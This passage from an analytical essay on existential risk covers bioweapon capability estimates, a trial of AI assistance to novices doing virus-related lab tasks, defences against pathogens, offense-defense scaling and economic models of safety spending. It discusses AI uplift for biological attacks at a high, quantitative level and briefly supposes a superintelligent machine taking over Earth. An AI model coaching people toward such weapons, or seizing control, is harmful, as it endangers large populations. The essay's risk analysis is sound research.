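Authorship is a questionable proxy for the ability to end civilization. Some people credited on genetics papers only did the statistics or raised the money, while many skilled technicians and industrial scientists publish nothing. More importantly, being able to use a standard technique is very different from being able to design something that would kill billions of people. Sotos's 180,000 is better understood as a guess at how many people might acquire that ability first if the technology made it possible.

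Righetti gets a similar number using a different method. He starts from the number of people with each level of education and enough money for equipment, then estimates what share could make a known virus and carry out a plan without being stopped. The result is about 89,000 people, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. He estimates that the number would rise to about 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) if future AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. People who could engineer a virus could not necessarily end civilization.

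The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Righetti estimates that most of the newly capable people have less training and are less likely to try, so multiplying a growing *E* by a fixed *P* would exaggerate the increase. His ranges are very wide (0.02% to 1.4% before, 0.15% to 12.75% after). The six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

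An experiment can test whether AI makes novices capable. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous biology. The other half had only the internet. Participants got no instructions beyond safety training and general training in using AI, so they had to work out how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

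The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded against 55%. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

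This null result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is still evidence against very large effects from the models of the time. Righetti, who also worked on the trial, would consider an "AI lab coach" dangerous if it raised the share of science graduates who succeed at a harder version of the work by at least 10 percentage points. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts AI's effect on the success rate between a 10-point decrease and a 7-point increase, and the top of that range is just short of his threshold.

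The tasks were also easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately, some in simplified form. On the other hand, the models all date from mid-2025, and both AI systems and people's skill in using them have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. About one novice in fifteen managed the core tasks within eight weeks using the internet but no AI. The work is still too difficult for most people, but far more could do it if somebody supplied the laboratory and the materials.

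### From devastation to existential catastrophe

Even a successful attack would not necessarily end humanity's prospects. Righetti counts a release as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people, and his central estimate of the death toll from such an epidemic is 2.5 million. That would be a terrible disaster, but it would kill about 0.03% of the world's population, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 480 times as high.

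The conversion has the form

h = d × c,

where *d* is the yearly rate of devastation and *c* is the chance that a devastation turns out to be an existential catastrophe. The reading of Bostrom's thought experiment given earlier implied a *d* of at least 13% a year. If *c* were 1.7%, the existential hazard would be about 0.22% a year. If devastation were much rarer, at 1% a year, *c* would have to be 22% to give the same hazard.

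Clancy shows how much informed people disagree about *c*. He estimates that the tournament specialists' forecasts imply 20 times as much yearly mortality risk as the superforecasters', but 140 times as much extinction risk. The two ratios would be similar if the groups disagreed only about how often disasters would occur, so the specialists must also think that extinction accounts for about seven times as large a share of the danger.

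The formula also works only up to the first devastation, because it assumes a constant hazard. With a *c* of 1.7%, civilization would on average suffer 57 devastations before the one that ended it. If each killed 15% of the people then alive and births did not make up the losses, fewer than a million people would remain. Long before that, *d* and *c* would have changed. Laboratories and supply chains might disappear, leaving fewer people able to make the weapon, or governments might fall, leaving nobody to stop those who still could. Survivors might also accept a security regime they had rejected before.

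### The starting hazard for the running example

The running example assumes a million people able to cause an existential catastrophe, each with a yearly chance of 2.23 in a billion of doing so. Here *P* already includes the chances that an attempt succeeds and that the damage is permanent, so no further conversion is needed:

h₀ = 1,000,000 × 2.23 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.00223 a year.

This is the hazard of 20% per century used earlier, which gives a median lifetime of about 310 years. Both inputs are illustrative. The *P* in the example means that about one capable person in 11 million would end civilization during a 40-year career. Bostrom guesses that the apocalyptic residual is more than one in a million, which is at least 11 times higher, although many people in that group might fail.

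The example is pessimistic compared with Righetti's estimates. In his scenario with strong AI assistance, a similar number of capable people together have a 1.05% chance of causing an epidemic each year. The hazard would reach *h*₀ only if about one in five of those epidemics were an existential catastrophe, which is hard to believe if a typical one kills 2.5 million people. The example therefore describes a world where about a million people have access to a far more destructive technology, not the present world. If only one in a thousand of Righetti's epidemics were existential, the hazard would be about one in 95,000 a year, which gives a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

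## Judging whether the need for prevention can end

The hazard in the running example comes from a million capable people who each have a tiny yearly chance of ending civilization, and it will last until one of those numbers changes. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the number of capable people, *E*, reflects the balance between attack and defence, so good protection lowers it. Changing what people want lowers *P*, the yearly chance that each of them ends civilization. Settling other planets would limit how much of humanity one attack could reach, and wiser institutions might make all of these changes easier.

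A change can reduce the risk without ending the need for a security regime, because the hazard has to stay low after policing ends. Suppose that, in the example, protection stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The hazard would fall to 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ a year, giving humanity an 80% chance of surviving 10,000 years without police, but only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving a million years.

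### General and tailored defences

Carl Shulman's list in the EA Forum entry on the time of perils is hopeful about what technology could do. He expects wealth and technology to protect humanity from natural disasters and to let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. He also expects AI systems with the right aims to block threats from AI systems with the wrong ones. He relies on detection, barriers and sterilization that are cheap enough to put everywhere to protect against biological weapons. If industry becomes more like information goods, he thinks cheap local production will let small supply chains regrow after a disruption.

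Local production would help survivors recover from an attack, but it would not prevent one. It would therefore lower *c*, the chance that a devastation turns out to be an existential catastrophe. But it might raise *E*, because a town that can make its own medicines from downloaded designs can probably make dangerous things too. For DNA synthesis, Bostrom suggests the opposite arrangement, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order and the public cannot buy the machines.

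Sotos gives several reasons to doubt the argument that no weapon could go unanswered for thousands of years. Biology might allow a long series of attacks that each need their own defence, much as hackers collect unfixed software flaws, so the danger could persist even if no single weapon worked for ever. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the world could be vulnerable for a million years. Influenza A has a genome of about 14,000 letters, so roughly 880 million variants differ from the original in just two places. Only a small fraction of these would be functionally distinct viruses, but Sotos thinks devising protection against all of them would be very hard.

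A defence can also fail after it has been invented. Unless doctors can vaccinate people beforehand, somebody has to detect a biological attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Leaders have to make the right decision about using the remedy in time, and an attacker could target their decision-making too. People might even refuse protection. Sotos imagines a future in which hospitals treat cancer with engineered viruses, so anyone vaccinated against such viruses could not have that treatment later.

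Finally, some attacks may have no possible defence. Every known form of life can adjust the activity of its genes to its surroundings, and Sotos suggests that an attack might exploit this ability so thoroughly that only removing it would stop the attack. He calls these considerations speculative, and they show only that a lasting vulnerability is possible, not that one is likely.

The million-year figure depends on the assumptions that each defence works against only one attack and that researchers develop the defences one after another. Vaccines often come close to meeting the first assumption, but Shulman's barriers do not, because a fine enough filter blocks particles of a certain size whatever genes they carry. In a paper on the Fermi paradox that Sotos cites, Cooper used a theorem about computer viruses to argue that no medical treatment can stop every possible self-replicating invader.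 Sotos leaves open whether the theorem strictly applies to biology, but even if it does, a filter can stop an invader without recognizing it.

Shulman and Sotos disagree largely about whether general defences can provide most of the protection needed. If they can, protection will already be in place when a new attack comes. If every attack needs a tailored response, defenders will always be behind attackers, because they cannot start work on a response until they know what the attack is.

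### Pathogens as a test case

The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) set out a plan for general defence against disease in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. He wants governments to delay the development and misuse of pandemic agents while others build systems that can detect threats reliably and prevent nearly all infections. The delay is a transitional regime that the defences are supposed to make unnecessary.

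Vaccines alone would probably arrive too late. The most ambitious vaccine programmes hope to develop and approve a new vaccine in 100 days. Esvelt said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. A terrorist could also release a virus at several airports at once, which would make it spread much faster than an outbreak that starts in one place.

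If infections double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in 30 days. An attacker who infects a thousand people on the first day is therefore a month ahead of a natural outbreak that starts from one case. At the same growth rate, a monitoring system that detects a virus when it has infected one person in a million, instead of one in a thousand, gives an extra month of warning.

Detection is hardest when a virus spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill, because hospitals see nothing unusual. Testing sewage or air for the virus's genetic material can get around this. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, lists among its publications a 2024 comparison of sampling strategies for such "stealth" threats and a 2025 paper on sampling indoor air for viruses. A warning is useful only if people can respond effectively to an unfamiliar disease, so the plan also needs physical protection.

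An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect eight, protection has to prevent more than 87.5% of infections. Several imperfect measures can do this together. Suppose air disinfection prevents 70% of infections and masks prevent 60% of the remainder. That leaves 12%, so each person infects 0.96 others on average and the epidemic slowly dies out.

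An outbreak that shrinks slowly can still infect many people. If each person infects an average of 0.96 others, an outbreak of 1,000 cases leads to another 24,000. If air disinfection prevented 90% of infections instead of 70%, each person would infect only 0.32 others, and the same outbreak would lead to about 470 more cases. These stronger measures would even contain a virus that each person would normally spread to 20 others, although 1,000 cases would still lead to about 4,000 more. Improvements that look modest can therefore determine whether a defence works against many pathogens or only against less contagious ones.

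A defence can prevent an existential catastrophe without preserving normal life. Jeremy's forum post *Delay, Detect, Defend* describes the aim as eliminating the virus while maintaining food, water, power, policing and healthcare. This is much cheaper than protecting every activity, because it mainly requires good equipment for essential workers. But those workers need the equipment before the attack, and they have to trust it enough to go to work during a lethal epidemic.

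Sotos's worry about bad decisions applies to stockpiled masks, because somebody has to notice the threat and order their use, but much less to air disinfection that runs all the time. Permanent measures cost more but need no warning, so they would work even against a virus that nobody had detected. However, a city that has gone fifty years without an epidemic may stop replacing the equipment, which would make it vulnerable again.

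Airborne disease looks like one of the more hopeful cases, because breaking the chain of infection works whatever the virus does inside the body. The equipment for this would not protect crops or livestock, though, and enclosing farmland would cost far more than protecting farmers. The equipment also would not help against an attack on the industries that keep a large population alive. Sotos thinks such an attack could end technical civilization without a very lethal weapon.

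### How attack and defence change with investment

The economics might favour defence in the long run even if they favour attack at first. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high, a pattern they call "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

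An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks explains how this works for software. When both sides start searching for flaws, the attacker benefits first, because the defender has missed most of the flaws the attacker finds. With enough searching, the defender finds and repairs every flaw, leaving the attacker nothing to exploit.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

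| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected usable flaws | Chance that at least one is usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. The defender gains the advantage only when both sides find nearly all of them. Even when both find 99%, the attacker still has a 63% chance of holding one that works. That risk may be tolerable for a bank that can recover from a theft, but not for a civilization that one attack could end.

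The number of flaws also matters. With a million flaws instead of 100, finding 99.9% of them would still leave the attacker with about 1,000. Software is a favourable case for the defender because a program is finite and its owners can rewrite it. Nobody can rewrite the human body as easily, and Sotos's variants of influenza suggest that very many biological attacks are possible. Search would favour the defender only if one repair, such as clean air, removed many flaws at once.

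Growing investment also helps only the people who make it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies spending money on cyberdefence. Leading technology companies already do, but an attacker who invests anything has an advantage over a defender who invests nothing. An organization that falls behind mostly harms itself and its customers. With a contagious disease, a country without defences could let the virus spread and mutate, so protection has to reach people who cannot pay for it. Markets also tend to undersupply safety, because those who pay for it get only part of the benefit.

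More spending on defence may even help attackers. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models cybersecurity using the insecurity added by an extra unit of offensive AI divided by the insecurity removed by an extra unit of defensive AI. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. Attackers in the model can erode the defender's AI tools, so they gain more from extra investment when the defender uses more of these tools. The ratio therefore rises as the defender invests, and the defender's initial advantage can shrink. The final outcome also depends on costs and on how each side responds, so the model doesn't show that defence is futile, but it shows that the favourable pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models is not a general law.

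Some technologies may favour attackers at any level of investment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation in the military scenarios they reviewed, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It adds that even a very capable AI protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. Defenders can hope to stay ahead with better tools while technology is still improving, but near a performance ceiling they lose that lead, and the outcome depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence.

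Bostrom has this situation in mind when he says that destruction might keep the advantage even at technological maturity. Nielsen (2023) makes this easier to believe in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive for other reasons, and those reasons would disappear if there were an easy way to release that much energy all at once. Strengthening every building in a city against such an explosion would cost far more. A filter can protect a person from a virus because the virus has to get inside the body, but an explosion next door can't be blocked in a similar way.

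But whether the need for prevention can end sometimes depends on more than physics. The forum post *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, and that the effect of any balance depends mostly on strategy and politics. Missile defences, for instance, can make rival states less secure. The post treats biotechnology as a partial exception where work on defence is very promising. Nielsen writes that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make. History and public health can therefore remove a vulnerability that the laws of physics would allow, or bring it back.

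### What distance protects against

Settling other planets would best protect humanity against dangers that contribute little to total existential risk. An asteroid or a supervolcano, for example, is extremely unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. As Thorstad points out, Ord puts existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand from natural causes, one in a thousand from climate change, and one in six from all causes. Eliminating both natural and climate risk would leave more than 99% of the total.

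Thorstad doubts that nearby settlements would survive the larger threats. He finds it hard to imagine scientists designing a pathogen to kill everyone on Earth but failing to get it to Mars, or a superintelligent machine taking over the Earth but failing to overcome Martian colonists. He may be too quick to dismiss the protection that distance gives against pathogens. The voyage takes several months, so a disease that kills within weeks would be unlikely to reach Mars by accident. The delay would not stop an attacker who deliberately sent the pathogen there or designed it to stay hidden for years.

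Sotos argues that each settled planet should have its own *E* and *P*, because treating them all as one civilization assumes that a single attack kills everybody. If three planets each had the running example's hazard and attacks were independent, the chance of all three dying within a century would be 0.8%, versus 20% for one planet. But if nobody resettled the dead planets, the chance that all three would be gone after 1,000 years would be 71%. Dispersal gives lasting protection only if survivors replace lost settlements faster than new disasters strike. Attacks also might not be independent, since the ships that carry settlers can carry pathogens and people who want to spread them.

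If one attack in ten could reach every settlement, humanity would still face a yearly risk of 0.022%, with a median lifetime of about 3,100 years, however many planets it settled.

Much greater distances would help more. Thorstad describes an argument by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that if nothing can travel faster than light, a civilization spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star. Thorstad replies that such a spread is many millennia away, too late to make the time of perils short. Sotos expects the dangerous biology to come first, because it is much easier than settling other stars and people want it for medicine. Settling space may be part of a very long-term solution, but humanity would need an earlier security regime or defence to survive until then. Some writers fear that settling space would increase existential risk,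 for example by contributing to wars.

### Changing motives

Bostrom expects little protection against cheap weapons from reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He suggests that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would plausibly reduce the expected risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

Bostrom starts from uncertainty about how destructive a new technology will be. If it makes killing at least a million people easy for an average person, he thinks it might be about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Reaching his threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would then take about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers, respectively. If the residual contained 8,000 people who could use the technology, halving it to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any of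 these cases. Halving helps only when the number of attackers required falls between the old size of the residual and the new one.

Bostrom doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. A factor of two covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The required number therefore has a 10% chance of falling within a particular factor-of-two range if the scale spans three orders of magnitude, and a 5% chance if it spans six.

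This seems to conflict with the formula *h* = *E* × *P*, in which halving *P* halves the hazard. In the running example, halving *P* would reduce the risk over the first century from 20% to 11%. The results differ because the example assumes a known and moderate hazard, while Bostrom averages over technologies that could be far more or far less dangerous. Better motives make a large difference only when the hazard is moderate. If an open vulnerability would destroy civilization within two years, halving the residual might delay the end by another two years. If the yearly hazard were one in a billion, there would be little risk to reduce.

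Programmes to change people's motives could make a regime's task easier, but they are unlikely to end it. Even if such a programme left nobody willing to use the weapon, new people are born every day and some of them will become ill, fanatical or desperate, so the programme would need to continue for as long as the weapon worked.

Screening people's motives could help more in a technology's early years. Bostrom notes that a black ball might at first be usable only by experts in a particular kind of laboratory. Closer checks on job applicants could then keep many dangerous people away from it for several years, until it became easy enough for everybody else to use. That would leave time to find a more lasting form of protection. The United States already requires institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess their staff. Bostrom sees two gaps in this system. Attackers can look for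 countries with weaker rules, and the checks focus on access to samples when information is increasingly the more important danger.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the apocalyptic residual is not fixed, because experience can lead people to join it. His example is the physicist Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual, and he recommends opposing totalitarian movements and helping people leave them.

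A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković does not measure the fraction. But if harsh surveillance makes more people want to destroy civilization, a security regime becomes harder to end safely because it increases the threat it exists to contain. Suppose a regime stops 90% of attacks but its cruelty doubles the number attempted. Successful attacks then fall by 80%, but if the regime ended suddenly, the hazard would be twice as high as before it began. A milder regime that stopped only 85% of attacks without increasing attempts would reduce successful attacks by 85%, and ending it would not leave the hazard higher than before.

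### Growing wiser

Sagan thought the underlying danger was that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord takes up this idea in *The Precipice*, comparing humanity to a young person who may mature. He hopes it will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. These would be traits of humanity as a whole, so civilization could become more patient even if the average person did not.

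Thorstad replies that neither of them explains in much detail what this wisdom would be, why it should increase dramatically, or how it would quickly make existential risk very low. People may become less prejudiced and think more about the future, but he considers these trends moderate, familiar and unlikely to be enough. He then examines how much two of Ord's virtues could achieve.

Unity would make governments care about the security of all humanity instead of only their own citizens. For a country with 5% of the world's population, that is 20 times as many people. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to countries of that size or larger, which is orders of magnitude less than the time of perils hypothesis needs. Only India and China are that large. The factor would be higher for every other country, but only about 25 for the United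 States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

In the running example, if twenty times as much concern led to a twentyfold fall in the hazard, humanity would have a 33% chance of surviving 10,000 years. A 90% chance requires a 210-fold fall. But we have no reason to expect risk to fall in exact proportion to the rise in concern. Unity might reduce the risk much more than Thorstad's calculation allows if the main obstacle were a few countries that refused to enforce common rules, since bringing them in could remove most of the danger at once. It might reduce the risk much less if nobody knew how to build a defence.

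Patience would mean giving proper weight to people not yet born. Some countries have tried citizens' assemblies or official commissioners who speak for future generations, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms have made governments pay more attention to climate change. But he doubts they could persuade an impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. Voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

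His reply shows that the hope for wisdom lacks a mechanism, but it doesn't show that wisdom would be useless. Wiser governments might install air disinfection before an epidemic, share defences with poorer countries, and avoid a dangerous line of research. These particular measures would reduce the hazard, so any prediction about the risk has to rest on their strength. Wisdom that worked only by keeping people vigilant would not close the vulnerability, because later generations would have to stay equally wise.

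### When temporary needs add up

Even if every vulnerability can close, the world will always need a security regime if new ones keep appearing before people have dealt with the previous one.

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose vulnerabilities open at random and independently at a rate of *a* per year, and each stays open for an average of *d* years. In the long run, the average number open at any time is *a* × *d*. The number varies around this average according to the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, so the share of time with none open is

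e⁻ᵃᵈ, or exp(−*ad*).

If a vulnerability opens every 50 years on average and lasts 20 years, *ad* is 0.4 and the world is free of vulnerabilities 67% of the time. If one opens every 20 years and lasts 60, *ad* is 3 and the share falls to 5%. In the same model, an unbroken stretch with at least one vulnerability open lasts (eᵃᵈ − 1)/*a* years on average. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

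| A vulnerability opens every | Each lasts on average | Share of time with none open | Average unbroken stretch with at least one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 20 years | 67% | 25 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 37% | 34 years |
| 50 years | 60 years | 30% | 116 years |
| 20 years | 60 years | 5% | 382 years |

In the first row, a regime would typically have to last about a generation. In the last row, it would have to stay in place for nearly four centuries, followed by a break averaging only 20 years. People living under it would reasonably call it permanent, even though researchers would eventually solve every problem that justified it.

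The hazards from open vulnerabilities also add up. If each one carried the running example's hazard and no regime existed, the average yearly hazard would be 0.09% in the first row and 0.67%, or three times the original figure, in the last.

Nobody knows the true value of *a*. Bostrom believes that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball. If the rate had been constant since 1800, about 225 years without one would suggest a 95% upper bound of about one every 75 years, which is lower than either rate in the table. This is weak reassurance, because research is much faster now than in 1800, and people in a world that had drawn one early might not have survived to make this estimate. Nielsen adds that new weapons rarely turn up by chance, because people use their growing understanding to search for them. He also describes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that humanity is extremely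 unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing and global governance. If that is true, there may be few or no vulnerabilities to close. He sees a continuum between this and Bostrom's hypothesis.

People can also change both numbers. Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which would show which lines of research lead to dangerous inventions. Researchers could then avoid some of those lines, which would lower *a*. He accepts that critics may find the task hopelessly complex, but replies that experts have often been wrong about what technology cannot do. A detailed map would also help anyone who wanted to make the dangerous inventions, so whoever draws it up would have to decide who could read it.

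Bostrom recommends shortening *d* through "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Ideally, the protection comes first and the vulnerability never arises. If that is impossible, shortening the time between the weapon and the defence by even one month could matter when every month carries a significant risk.

Modest reductions in both *a* and *d* would have a large effect, because their product is in an exponent. If vulnerabilities in the last row of the table opened half as often and lasted half as long, the share of time with none open would rise from 5% to 47%, and the average unbroken stretch with at least one open would fall from 382 years to 45.

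None of this helps with a vulnerability that never closes. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20 vulnerabilities open before humanity reaches technological maturity, and that each independently has a 5% chance of never closing because destruction keeps the advantage. The chance that all 20 eventually close is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that the world will need a permanent regime for at least one of them, however quickly researchers deal with the rest.

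## Whether growing wealth can keep buying safety

If some vulnerabilities never close, people will have to pay for prevention indefinitely. Economic growth might help, because a society that keeps getting richer can afford more monitoring, policing and protective equipment each year. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have modelled whether a richer society would choose to buy more safety, and whether this would lower the hazard fast enough for civilization to last.

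In the first version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019, the hazard is

h = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety and δ is a constant. Safety here includes pollution control, secure laboratories and treaties against nuclear proliferation. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%. The hazard therefore grows at ε times the growth rate of consumption minus β times the growth rate of safety.

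Suppose ε is 0.5, β is 1, and consumption and safety both grow by 2% a year. The hazard then falls by 1% a year (0.5 × 2% − 1 × 2% = −1%). With the running example's starting hazard, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving indefinitely. If ε is instead 1 and β is 0.5, the hazard rises by 1% a year, and the chance of surviving is 68% for one century and 1.4% for three.

Aschenbrenner suspects that ε is larger than β. Output and man-made existential risk have both grown enormously over the past century, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. If the hazard rose even though safety's share did not fall, the formula implies that ε exceeds β. But he found no good data on safety spending, and nobody has measured the hazard. A few inventions, above all nuclear weapons, might also account for most of the rise in the hazard, in which case we can infer little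 from it about the effect of another 1% of consumption.

### Why the hazard might rise and then fall

If ε exceeds β, a society that always spends the same share of its resources on safety is doomed. Aschenbrenner hopes the share will rise because safety becomes more attractive as people get richer. Another thousand dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one, but a rich person has at least as much reason to want another year of life.

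The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Aschenbrenner's illustration γ is 1.5, and people who consume $20,000 a year value an extra year of life at $80,000. If their consumption quadrupled to $80,000, by his formula they would be willing to pay $800,000 for the extra year, ten times as much.

Health care offers some support. An earlier version of Clancy's paper, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), notes that health's share of spending has risen sharply. But people who pay for their own treatment get most of the benefit, which is not true of people who pay to prevent a global catastrophe.

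In the model, society moves workers from consumption to safety until one more worker would be equally valuable in either. The ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is then

βq / (1 − εq)

where *q* is the hazard multiplied by the value of humanity's future, measured in years of current consumption. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses an ε of 0.4 and a β of 0.3. With these values, 5% of workers produce safety when *q* is 0.16, 33% when it is 1, and 75% when it is 2.

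A poor society has a low *q*, so nearly everybody produces consumption goods and the hazard rises. The rising hazard and the rising value of life both increase *q*, which draws more people into safety work. The hazard peaks when safety output is growing ε/β times as fast as consumption (a third faster, with these values), and it falls once safety output grows faster than that. The hazard therefore follows an inverted U, which economists call a Kuznets curve after a similar pattern that some have found in pollution. This would explain the time of perils as a period when people are rich enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

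People may shift resources to safety even if they don't care about distant generations. The decision-makers in Aschenbrenner's model discount the future by 2% a year and still do so because they value their own lives. But when ε exceeds β, γ must be greater than 1, or the hazard levels off above zero and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Most studies of investment and work decisions put γ above 1, but they concern ordinary choices by people much poorer than those in the model's distant future.

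Research must also be productive enough. In the model, long-run growth comes from a growing population that produces more ideas. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range in which each 1% of population growth eventually adds 0.5 to 2 percentage points to growth in output per person. If (ε − β)/β is greater than this number, the hazard rises even when nearly everybody works on safety. In the unfavourable example above, where ε is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1, so the world could be saved if the number is 2 but not if it is 0.5.

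| Relative strength of consumption and safety | Hazard if safety's share stays fixed | Hazard under the best policy | Safety's share of workers in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Tends to 0% or 100%, depending on γ |
| ε moderately above β, γ above 1 | Grows without limit | Rises, then falls towards zero | Tends to 100% |
| ε moderately above β, γ at most 1 | Grows without limit | Settles above zero | Tends to 100% |
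| ε far above β | Grows without limit | Catastrophe is certain | No stable long-run path |

Even in the hopeful case in the second row, the hazard may decline only slowly. If each 1% of population growth adds 1% to growth in output per person, the simulation's parameters imply that the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.1% a year. That figure also assumes that the population grows by 1% a year forever, and without population growth, safety technology in the model stops improving.

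### Safety spending that never stops

Knowledge of how to produce safety accumulates in Aschenbrenner's model, but the hazard in any year depends on how much safety people produce that year. In the favourable example, where β is 1, halving safety output would immediately double the hazard. Freezing safety output while consumption kept growing would turn the hazard's yearly 1% fall into a 1% rise. Past spending never makes future spending unnecessary, so nothing in the formula represents closing a vulnerability.

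When ε exceeds β, safety's share of workers and scientists approaches 100%. Consumption per person can still grow, because the economy can grow faster than consumption's share of it shrinks. When ε is below β, safety's share can fall towards zero while the hazard keeps falling. In the favourable example, this happens if γ is below 2 and each percentage point of population growth adds one percentage point to growth in output per person.

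A society could spend money on protection indefinitely without permanent surveillance. Permanent air disinfection and a police force that searches homes both cost money every year, but their dangers are very different. The models include only the cost, so we cannot use them to predict which of the two a society would end up with.

### Speeding up and slowing down

If technology creates the danger, slowing it down seems prudent. In the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this is often a mistake. They presented the work to the American Economic Association in January 2025. Their simplest model has no safety policy, and the hazard depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The cumulative hazard is then

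∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA

which adds up, over every level of technology, the hazard at that level multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Faster development means less time at each level, so it cannot increase the total.

For instance, suppose humanity must pass through one stage with a hazard of 0.05% a year and then another at the running example's 0.223%, after which the hazard is practically zero. At normal speed, each stage lasts a century. At double speed, the risk over the first hundred years is higher (13% instead of 5%) because humanity reaches the more dangerous stage sooner, but the chance of getting through both stages rises from 76% to 87%. People living through the acceleration would see the danger increase and might wrongly conclude that the acceleration was harming humanity's long-run prospects.

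Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard might fall at first, but humanity would then have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

This result depends on several assumptions. Every level of technology has some hazard, so there is no safe level at which to stop. Development passes through the same levels at any speed, so vaccines speed up or slow down together with the engineering of pathogens. The danger does not depend on how fast new technologies arrive. Faster development helps only if the hazard eventually falls quickly enough for the cumulative hazard to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain even with a temporary acceleration, though a permanent acceleration might make survival possible.

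Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard depends on time as well as technology. It equals the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + *t*)², perhaps because institutions improve over time regardless of technological progress. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative hazard is finite. If it grows like (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of surviving forever is zero. This is a reason to want slower science if treaties and trustworthy institutions take decades to build however fast science moves.

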